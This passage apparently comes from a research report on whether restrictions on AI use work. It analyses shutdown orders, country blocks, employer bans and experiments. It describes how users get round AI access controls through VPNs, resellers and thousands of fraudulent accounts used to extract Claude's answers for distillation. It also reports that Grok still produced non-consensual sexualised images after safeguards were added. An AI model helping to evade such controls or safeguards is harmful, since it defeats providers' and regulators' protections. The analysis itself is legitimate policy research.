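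*Quantitative Analysis* concluded that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost. This is possible but hard to establish, because Z.ai began rolling out a new model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, and a good, cheap model would have attracted customers anyway. Traffic to GLM models rose from about 63 billion tokens a day to about 330 billion, an extra 1.9 trillion a week. Even on the more generous assumption, Anthropic's shortfall was only 1 trillion a week, so at least roughly half of GLM's new traffic must have come from somewhere else.

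The effect was small partly because few people had come to depend on Fable 5. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged the damage limited because, after three days, few firms had built the model into their products. Fable 5 was also expensive. The investor Tunguz cited figures from the payments company Ramp that put it at only 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after launch, when customers could use it freely again.

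Security teams had more to lose, because many organisations were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did, and an older model was a poor replacement for that work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". No evidence has emerged that this happened, though security teams would have little reason to publicise their workarounds.

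### A withdrawal that users overturned

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users were upset, particularly those who liked GPT-4o's warm manner and had come to treat it as a companion. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep using it, and it was back within a week.

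OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates how attached people were to the model, because users without a subscription couldn't choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most of those who complained in August had six months to get used to its successors.

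OpenAI had no technical difficulty turning GPT-4o off either time. It brought the model back in August because it had little to gain from keeping it unavailable and stood to lose subscribers. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted its models back as much as its customers did, and said so on the first evening. But it could not restore them without risking prosecution, so protest could end that shutdown only by persuading the government.

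The two withdrawals also differed in how well the replacement met users' needs. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests, but that didn't matter to someone who wanted GPT-4o's company. A developer who lost Fable 5 could get much the same kind of help from Opus 4.8.

### Models that nobody can switch off

The developer of an open-weight model can't switch it off as Anthropic can switch off its own models. Users load a file of parameters into a program on their own hardware, and neither the file nor the program needs to contact the developer. If the developer goes bankrupt or receives a government order, existing copies will still work as before. People can also retrain a copy on their own data and pass it on under another name, so no complete list of copies exists. The developer can withhold future versions, and few individuals own the servers that the largest models need, but a firm that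 already has the file and the servers can keep using the model.

Z.ai took advantage of this in June by releasing GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, and announcing that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) quoted analysts who expected the American order to push companies and governments towards openly licensed models. If they are right, a government that often orders providers to switch models off will gradually have fewer users it can cut off. But the shift had begun well before the order. In the week before Fable 5 came out, four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, handled two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic.

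American firms have adopted Chinese open-weight models too. The Republican chairs of two US House committees criticised them for it in a report of 20 November 2026, giving Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives.

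The chairs acknowledged that firms choose these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because they work well. Gordon put the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 for a million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5. The saving on a finished task can be smaller than these prices imply, because some cheap models use far more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* put the figures at about 42,000 for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. Firms that run a model on their own servers also keep their data in-house and are safe from the kind of shutdown that Anthropic's customers went through. After that shutdown, Forrester advised firms to explore running models locally and to find back-up suppliers outside the United States.

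The warning that removal would take years is a forecast, and Tursio and Verint, discussed in the previous section, replaced their models much faster than that. Removal could take longer for a firm that has retrained an open-weight model on its own data, because it would have to retrain another model. It could take longer still across a whole economy in which nobody knows who has copies. Large American companies would probably obey an order to delete their copies, but officials would have to find out who was using the models and punish those who refused, which they never had to do with users of Fable 5.

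### Which terms of the inequality change

In the inequality from the previous section, a user obeys when the expected penalty plus the cost of a workaround, p × F + c, is at least v − s, the value lost by switching to the best permitted alternative. A shutdown at the provider raises c. To keep using Fable 5 after 12 June, a user would have had to steal its parameters, which would have cost far more than most people could gain from the model. With c that high, the government doesn't need to catch or punish users.

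The chance of getting caught (p) and the penalty (F) still matter, but they now apply to the provider. Officials can check within seconds whether a public model is responding, so p is close to 1, and in this case F included criminal charges. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as available to hundreds of millions of people, and its decision to obey was enough to end access for all of them.

The shutdown doesn't change v, and s depends on what else the order forbids. Opus 4.8 kept s close to v for most people who lost Fable 5, which is probably why so little else changed. An order that covered every hosted model would make the gap between v and s much larger. People who could no longer close that gap by cheating would have more reason to press for a reversal or to download a model that still worked. For a firm with an open-weight model already on its servers, c is close to zero, so only p × F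 would deter it.

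## Blocking a service by country

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everybody because it couldn't check its users' nationality. Checking which country a connection comes from is much easier, and governments and AI companies have used that check to block a service in one country while it keeps running elsewhere. Some users get around these blocks, though it is hard to say how many. Even so, a block can push a provider to change its product. The best-known finding about these blocks is that Italy's block on ChatGPT halved programmers' output for two days, but that finding concerns a rare event in one group of programmers.

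### How a location block works

Every connection to the internet has an IP address, a number that other computers use to send replies to it. Internet providers hold these numbers in batches, and commercial databases record the country that each batch serves. A company that runs a chatbot can look up the address behind each request and refuse requests from a particular country. It can also require a phone number or bank card from a permitted country when people open an account, and app stores can stop offering the app to customers registered elsewhere. If the company won't cooperate, a government can order internet providers in its country to block the service.

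Most of these checks depend on where a connection appears to start. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so the chatbot's owner sees only that server's address. VPNs have many ordinary uses, such as remote working. They take some trouble to set up, may cost a few pounds a month and can slow the connection.

People who get round such a block rarely risk a penalty. In Italy, OpenAI faced a possible fine, but people who kept using ChatGPT did not. In the inequality from the earlier sections, p × F is then roughly zero, so users obey only if the effort and expense of the workaround, c, is at least as large as what they would lose by obeying, v − s. Much of that effort and expense comes at the start. Suppose the workaround takes an hour to arrange and the block lasts four weeks. Someone who saves ten minutes a week with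 the chatbot would lose only forty minutes by waiting, so she waits. A colleague who saves three hours a week would lose twelve hours, so he arranges the workaround immediately.

A block can therefore stop most users while most of the use continues. For example, 80 casual users might each send 5 requests a week and 20 heavy users might each send 100. If all the casual users give up and all the heavy users find a way round the block, it has stopped 80% of the people, but residual use is 2,000 ÷ 2,400, or 0.83. Real use was just as lopsided among the Prolific workers in the first section.

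### Italy's order and OpenAI's response

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering a fault that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, soon decided that the service broke Italian and European privacy law, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, noted that no press article had warned of a ban.

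OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking Italian IP addresses. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that young people, companies and start-ups were losing a work tool that the rest of Europe still had. The block ended on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks to keep out children under 13 and gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training.

The order makes a good natural experiment because Italians had no time to prepare for it, and the Garante issued it for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's effect on their productivity.

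### Whether programmers' output halved

Most studies of the block compare the change in Italy with the change in similar countries. This method is called difference-in-differences because researchers subtract the second change from the first. They have to assume that Italy and the other countries would have followed similar trends without the block, so they check whether the trends were similar before it.

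In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure of output was the release, a packaged version of a program that other people can download and install. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it, and looked separately at developers whose GitHub profile named a company or other organisation. In this group, the chance of publishing a release on a given day rose by 0.2 percentage points among the Austrians and French and fell by 1.0 point among the Italians. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, a fall of 1.2 points. That is half the average chance of 2.4%, so they reported that output had fallen by around 50%.

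That headline is too strong. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. Broader measures, such as the amount of code uploaded and the number of changes proposed, showed no significant fall. Developers who named no organisation showed no significant change even in releases, and by the Wednesday the effect had faded for everyone. A team that postponed a release because one member was busy looking for a way back to ChatGPT would add to the measured fall on the Monday, even if it wrote as much code as usual that week.

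Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which gives the 50% figure little support. It followed more than 36,000 developers over the four working days before the block and the four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. The main measure was now whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which happened on about 23% of days. The block's estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error allows for an average fall of at most about 4%. If this measure had halved on two of the four days, the average would have fallen by about a quarter. Releases may still have dipped for two days, but programmers in general kept working.

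The average combined different results for newer and longer-standing users. Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these developers proposed. Longer-standing users closed about 40% fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), but they had closed few to begin with, and the fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

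Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had given them wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. But part of the effect may be seasonal. When the researchers applied the same method to the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, newer Italian users showed a rise of 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 points in 2023. The 2022 figure is too imprecise to prove a seasonal pattern, but it is close enough to the 2023 figure to be a concern. The evidence for the improvement in accepted changes is stronger, because that result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

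*Beyond Code* found the opposite for beginners. It covered 16 weeks, including the whole block, and measured output by counting new projects, code uploads and proposed changes. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. More experienced users showed no significant change.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | *Beyond Code*, 2025 |
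|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block covered | First five working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
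| Newer users | No significant change in releases | Output up | Output down 15.2% |

One of the two later studies counts the most recent quarter of accounts as newer users, and the other counts roughly the most recent half. They also cover different lengths of time. Neither difference seems enough to turn a rise into a fall, because *Beyond Code* found an overall drop of 8.7% in the first week alone, when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw none. The loss in *Beyond Code* was also oddly uneven. Compared with the week before the block, Italian output was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and 7% lower in the fourth. The fourth week included a public holiday on a Tuesday, and the study adjusted for the number of working days but not for people who also took the Monday off.

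Together, the studies are consistent with a loss of output of perhaps 5% to 10%, or with no loss. They don't show whether beginners lost or gained.

They also disagree about what Italians could use instead. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot Bard were still accessible. *Beyond Code* dates Bard's European launch to July 2023, as do Bertomeu and colleagues, and Claude's to May 2024. GitHub Copilot was certainly available, for a fee. To test whether people switched to it, *Beyond Code* compared programming languages that Copilot fully supported with those that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. The difference is consistent with some people switching, but it is well within the margin of error.

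### Signs of workarounds

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a method called synthetic control to look for evidence that Italians were getting round the block. A single neighbour is rarely a perfect comparison for a whole country, so researchers combine data from many countries into an artificial Italy that closely tracks the real one before the rule changes. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect of the change. Kreitmeir and Raschky built their artificial Italy from other members of the European Union.

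On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher in Italy than in its artificial counterpart, on a scale that runs to 100. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. The researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to detect, was about 9% higher than expected, while use of the ordinary entry points hardly changed.

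These figures show that some people looked for a workaround and that some probably found one, but they don't show how many did either. Searches may fall because people have found a workaround or because they have given up. Tor is a niche service, so its usage is a poor guide to what the much larger number of ChatGPT users did. Neither figure counts requests to ChatGPT, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate residual use for the Italian block.

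The search figures cast doubt on one check in *Beyond Code*. To rule out distortion from VPNs, *Beyond Code* repeated its analysis using only the first week, on the assumption that few people would have set one up by then. But interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the keenest users may have lost ChatGPT for only a few hours.

In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the two-day drop and quick recovery to the time people spent finding a way around the block. That is plausible for the developers whose releases fell, but the later paper found no general drop to explain for everyone else.

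### Analysts and investors

A study of financial analysts provides better evidence that the block cut people off. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same companies. News about a company reached both groups, but only the analysts in Italy lost ChatGPT. Judging by software that detects AI-written text, they used AI less during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the analysts abroad, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted, as one would expect if the block was responsible. Mirova, an investment firm that summarised the research, put the fall in the number of forecasts at 29%.

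Employers' network rules help explain why analysts lost access while programmers could easily keep it. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many companies, especially listed ones with strict network security, don't let staff use their own VPNs. People who write open-source code more often work for themselves or for small firms with fewer rules. An analyst at a bank therefore couldn't use a VPN on the office network to get around the location block. The analyst could still have used a phone at home, but drafting a confidential forecast that way is slower and could get the analyst fired.

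In an earlier working paper, Bertomeu and colleagues studied share prices, ranking companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with. Over the four weeks of the block, shares in the most exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than expected, based on less exposed companies and similar firms elsewhere in Europe. WashU, the university of one of the researchers, reported that newer and smaller Italian firms lagged behind larger and more established ones by about 7%. The researchers' explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving small firms cheap access to skills that large ones already had in-house.

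A month without a chatbot is unlikely to have cut any company's value by 9%. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, and the exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT came back. Investors were probably reacting to the chance of further Italian restrictions on AI, a possibility the researchers also raise. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. The fall in share prices shows that investors took the order seriously, but the analysts' behaviour is much better evidence that the block reduced use.

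### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

People in Italy were already using ChatGPT when they lost access to it, whereas OpenAI had not offered it in China, Russia or Iran. The Chinese government also separately told the country's large technology companies not to provide it. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024; published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2025), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before peer review.

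Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and underused others. Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT came out and had ChatGPT polish them. They trained four standard text-sorting programs to tell the originals from the polished versions. Each program estimates the probability that ChatGPT has worked on a new abstract, and the abstract counts as AI-assisted if the average of the four estimates is above 50%.

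The resulting classifier did better than two commercial detectors, including on published papers whose authors had declared using AI. It flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch, nearly all of them presumably in error, but this rate wasn't consistently higher for countries without access.

By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. Over the whole study period, after adjustment for month and subject, use was higher where OpenAI prohibited it, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in fields such as computer science, maths and physics. Neither group of fields showed a significant difference during the first ten weeks or so after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival.

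The need for help with English doesn't explain the whole gap. Chinese scientists may have had more use for the tool, because someone who has to publish in a foreign language gains more from an automatic editor than a native speaker does. If so, the restriction might have reduced use in China from a level that would otherwise have been even higher. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. Again, there was no difference in the first weeks.

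The test is weaker evidence that the restriction had no effect. China produced more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries, so the comparison is largely between China and a few of its neighbours, which may differ in the pressure to publish or in how readily scientists take up new software. Calculating residual use also requires knowing how often Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT with unrestricted access, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If they would have used it on 30% of their abstracts, for example, the observed 22% would mean that the restriction cut use by about a quarter.

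Some of the flagged abstracts may also have been written with a different chatbot. That is unlikely to account for much of the Chinese figure, because Google's and other American chatbots had similar restrictions, and the first major Chinese one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023. The classifier also analyzes only the wording of abstracts, so it would miss scientists in the United States or Germany who may have been using ChatGPT mainly to write code. Even with these doubts, it is safe to conclude that scientists in China commonly used ChatGPT when they weren't supposed to have it.

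Bao and colleagues describe how sellers quickly began to help users get around blocking by offering ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. Once such a market exists, buyers need no technical skill, so determined users have less of an advantage over casual ones. The Italian block was probably too short for much of a market to develop, but the Chinese restriction has lasted for years, which gives sellers a reason to invest.

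The scientists gained little, at least by the study's measures. Biomedical preprints that showed signs of ChatGPT ranked about two percentiles higher than expected for views and downloads, with no detectable gain in citations or in the standing of the journal. The scientists may have valued the time they saved more than any effect on their readers. A workaround can be worthwhile even if its benefits are small, as long as it is easy enough.

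### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

A privacy regulator may not care much that some people get round a block, provided the company fixes the problem. OpenAI took four weeks to make changes that satisfied the Garante, and it extended the new privacy rights to people across Europe. It acted because of the threat of a fine and the loss of an entire lawful market, both of which it faced however many Italians had a VPN.

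The same regulator got less from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot became very popular in January 2025. When the Garante asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, the companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately, without setting an end date, and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it kept it, and the order couldn't reach downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

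OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers and had strong reason to settle, whereas DeepSeek denied doing any business in Italy. DeepSeek later cooperated more with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed a case in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can generate false information.

South Korea's restriction was milder and achieved more. On 15 February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on the recommendation of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The suspension allowed people who already had the app to keep using it, and the website still worked, so their continued use was not a breach. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law.

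The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts to that firm and had let users opt out of having them used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a revised privacy policy in Korean. The suspension had achieved most of what the commission wanted, so ending it doesn't count as a reversal.

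The commission may have got this result partly because it asked for so little. The halt to new downloads stopped DeepSeek's growth in South Korea but left it with enough users to be worth keeping. There seems to be no study of how far the suspension reduced DeepSeek's use, and the effect would be difficult to estimate because curiosity about the app was bound to fade after January anyway. South Koreans certainly kept using AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* describes the country as one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing markets and ranks it 18th in the world by AI use, up from 25th.

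### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In the first days of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI limited the image tool on its social network, X, to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Neither country blocked X, although xAI had built Grok into it.

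Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had told its regulator about the new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises, and warned that it could block Grok again.

Blocks in two medium-sized markets can't fully explain the safeguards. British regulators and the attorney general of California opened investigations in the same week, and the European Commission was also pressing X. xAI had far more to lose in those places. The blocks probably added to the pressure by showing that governments would act within days, but the safeguards might well have come without them.

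A location block protects people only from users inside the country who don't use a VPN. A woman in Jakarta whose photograph is online can still be the victim of someone abroad. Safeguards added by the provider apply to every user, wherever they appear to be, so they would have done more than any block if they had worked fully. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok some weeks later could still get it to produce sexualised pictures of people who, they told it, had not consented. The right measure of success would be the number of abusive images made before and after, more than residual use of Grok, but no reliable figures have appeared for either.

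### Keeping American models out of China

OpenAI and Anthropic apply their own location blocks to China. Unlike the Italian and Malaysian blocks, which could win concessions even if some people got around them, these are meant only to keep users out. Every workaround therefore counts directly against their aim, with no possible concession to make up for it.

OpenAI's early accounts required both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao and colleagues recount that the company nevertheless kept detecting traffic from China, from software that connected directly to its models. On 9 July 2024 it began taking further steps to block such traffic. This affected Chinese firms that had built products on OpenAI's models, and Chinese competitors quickly offered them a replacement. For a business with customers and a reputation, an official domestic supplier is safer than a connection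 that might fail at any time. The restriction may therefore have led many companies to switch, even while individual scientists carried on as before.

In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever the company operated. Some Chinese-owned companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, where their connections passed every location check. Disguising a request's location with a VPN doesn't change who owns the business. However, ownership is harder to check than an IP address, and the rule relies on customers telling the truth or on Anthropic finding out that they haven't.

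Five months later Anthropic published the most detailed account so far of how developers get around a country restriction. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. MiniMax held about 13 million of these exchanges. Anthropic traced much of the access to commercial resellers, which spread traffic across large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers to make them harder to spot. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller replaced it with another.

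Anthropic was campaigning for tighter controls on China at the time, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious. But its figures include only the accounts it had caught. They also don't measure residual use, since nobody knows how much Claude these companies would have used if Anthropic had sold it to them openly. With legal access they might have sent far more than 16 million requests, or the same number at lower cost.

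For this purpose the missing denominator matters less than usual, because three well-funded laboratories got millions of the answers they wanted. A restriction that turned away every student and small business in China, but not these three, would leave little residual use and still miss the customers it was most meant to stop. Resale also makes a restriction harder to enforce. Anthropic can refuse a request that comes from Shanghai, but a request from a reseller's account looks much like any other, so the company has to watch how customers behave to recognise it.

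## Telling workers and reviewers not to use AI

Getting round a location block takes at least some effort, but an employer's ban is often only an instruction, and workers who want to ignore it can use the same chatbot on their own phones. The surveys behind news reports that most office workers ignore such bans don't show that. A better survey, from Denmark, suggests that people use AI much less where their employer forbids it, but it relies on self-reports. When researchers checked people's work instead, they found that some had used AI after agreeing not to.

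### Samsung's ban

In March 2023 Samsung's chip division began letting its staff use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to the Korean press, employees had put confidential material into it three times. Two of the leaks involved program code, and the third came from an employee who wanted minutes of an internal meeting. Samsung had no way to get the material back from OpenAI's servers. It first limited prompts to 1,024 bytes, which is under 200 words of English. At the start of May it banned ChatGPT and similar tools from company computers, tablets and phones, and from its internal networks. In a memo obtained by Bloomberg, Samsung also told staff not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices, and warned that they could be fired for breaking the rules.

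Samsung could block the websites on its own machines and networks, but elsewhere it had to trust its employees. Even a Pentagon official uses Claude at home. Samsung's staff had some reason to cooperate, since 65% of respondents to an internal survey the month before thought these services posed a security risk.

Samsung called the ban temporary and said it was working on a safe way to use the technology. In November 2023 it unveiled its own model, Gauss, which its employees were already using. Gauss raised s, the value of the permitted alternative in the compliance inequality. It also dealt with the original worry, because what employees type into Gauss stays with Samsung. The company wanted employees to use Gauss instead of ChatGPT. But it doesn't seem to have published figures on how many kept using ChatGPT in the meantime, so outsiders can't tell how well the ban held.

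Many other employers also restricted ChatGPT at first and later relented. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) describes this shift in Denmark, where employers had worried about confidential data and wrong answers. By late 2024, only about 6% of employers in the occupations studied forbade chatbots. The remaining bans were mostly in work that involves sensitive data, such as financial advice, or depends on accurate facts, such as law.

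### "Two-thirds of office workers"

The claim, mentioned in the first section, that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools comes from PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). PagerDuty, which sells software that helps companies run their IT systems, hired the polling firm Wakefield Research to survey 1,250 office workers online in April 2026. All of them worked outside IT, for companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in the United States, Britain, Australia or Japan. Among those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used it "even though they believed they were not allowed under company policies".

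The claim became broader and stronger as it was repeated. In its press release, PagerDuty (2026) applied the figure to all office professionals, including those who had never used AI for work. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* changed "believed" to "knew". Udinmwen, writing for the same site, described the workers as "secretly using banned AI tools".

The figure changes little when applied to all respondents. In the whole sample, 88% had put work-related information into a public AI tool, so presumably at least that many had used AI for work. Even if nobody else had, 66% of that group would be 58% of all respondents.

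More importantly, the survey asked what respondents believed, and some were probably guessing at the policy. When PagerDuty asked AI users why they might hide their use, 29% said they weren't sure whether it was allowed. 87% of respondents thought their company's leaders trusted employees to work out which AI tools suited their jobs. Many people must therefore have believed both that the policy forbade a tool and that their bosses were happy for them to choose, which is much weaker than a clear order to stop. Four in five also thought that leaders followed different rules, or got different treatment under them, which gives everyone else less reason to take the rules seriously.

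Employers evidently knew about the unauthorised AI use of a large share of these workers, so "secretly" is the wrong word for it. Because of this use, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback. If these answers are accurate, the chance of getting caught over a few years is substantial, though the survey doesn't show whether people stopped afterwards.

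PagerDuty also had a commercial interest in the result. In the press release, its chief technology officer urged executives to steer employees' enthusiasm into "proven platforms that offer governance", and PagerDuty sells such a platform. This interest may help explain why the headline is about disobedience rather than confusing policies, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

Surveys of "unapproved" tools are even weaker evidence about bans. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The figure appears to come from Ricoh, which sells office equipment and services. Asking about monthly use is better than asking about any past use, but if a company keeps a list of approved tools, every other tool is unapproved, including those the IT department has never heard of. At the surveying firm in the first section,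 the colleague who gave up Plume for a rival chatbot was obeying the memo while using an unapproved tool. Deloitte's British survey also combined banned tools with tools that an employer would merely disapprove of.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of software professionals who are blind or have low vision, gives a better idea of why some people defy a clear ban. Eight participants worked for companies that didn't allow generative AI, and five of them admitted using it in secret. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop to protect themselves. One saw the choice as either using AI behind the scenes or accepting being slower than colleagues. These workers may lose more than most by obeying, which would make their v unusually high, and eight people are too few to show how common defiance is. But they knew the rule, which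 we can't assume of many of PagerDuty's respondents.

### Danish workplaces that forbid chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard's data can be used to compare people who work under a ban with similar people who don't. In late 2024, they and Denmark's national statistics office invited 115,000 workers to take a survey. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching, law and software development. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers.

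The sample is much better than a commercial online panel. The researchers drew it from government registers, so they could check that the people who answered resembled those who didn't in age, sex, earnings and experience. They also randomly varied the prize for taking part. A bigger prize brought in some people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, and their answers were much like everyone else's.

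About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots and another 21% allowed it. Most of the remaining workers said their employer had no policy or that they didn't know what it was. Use rose steeply with the employer's support:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work | Workers who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
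| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

The 41% figure covers employers that allowed chatbots without promoting them, employers that had no policy, and the few that had a ban, so it doesn't measure defiance.

An earlier version of the study looked at bans separately. Among workers in the same occupation and with similar characteristics, those whose employers forbade using chatbots for work were about a third as likely to have done so as other workers. About 60% of all workers surveyed had used one for work, so a third of that would be around 20%.

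If the ban explains the whole difference, residual use is about 0.33, counted in people. But the comparison includes workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so part of the gap comes from that encouragement rather than from the ban. The 20% at workplaces with a ban is about half the 41% at workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, which gives a residual use of about 0.5. That may be a fairer estimate of what happens when an employer with no particular enthusiasm for AI bans it.

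Both estimates could be wrong in either direction. They count anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, including people who stopped when the ban began, which makes bans look less effective than they are. Two other factors could make bans look more effective than they are. Employers can more easily ban AI when their staff have little use for it, and those staff would have used it less anyway. People may also hide forbidden use, even from a statistics office that promises confidentiality.

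Men were more likely than women to use chatbots in general. Where employers banned chatbots, far fewer people used them, but about 80% of that gap remained. Men must therefore have made up a larger share of the people who used chatbots despite a ban than of chatbot users overall.

*The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) also reported that Danish workers saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT, but that employers' restrictions often held them back. The survey was done in 2023 and covered only ChatGPT. Counts of breaches miss workers who obey restrictions, and the Danish data suggest there are many of them.

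### An experiment with 720 crowd workers

An experiment on a platform for paid online tasks can come close to randomly assigning some employers to ban AI, which a survey can't do. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 720 people on Prolific, the platform from the first section, to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in July 2023. The task is tedious for people, but a chatbot can do it easily. About three weeks earlier, the same researchers had given the task to other workers with no instructions about AI, and roughly a third had used a language model.

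This time the researchers divided the workers at random into nine groups, combining three forms of request with three versions of the web page. They made no request about AI to some workers, and asked others indirectly by requesting a summary "in your own words". They directly told the rest not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that they would be monitoring them. One version of the page showed the abstract as ordinary text, another showed it as an image that workers couldn't copy, and the third blocked copying and pasting.

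To estimate how many workers had used AI, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by OpenAI's models. They used it to estimate the probability that each new summary was AI-written, then averaged these probabilities for each group. The workers also reported afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. In the table, residual use is each group's estimate divided by 27.6%, the estimate for workers who were given ordinary text and no request to avoid AI.

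| Request | Page | Estimated AI use | Residual use | Admitted using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary text | 27.6% | 1.00 | 15.8% |
| None | Image | 21.5% | 0.78 | 10.4% |
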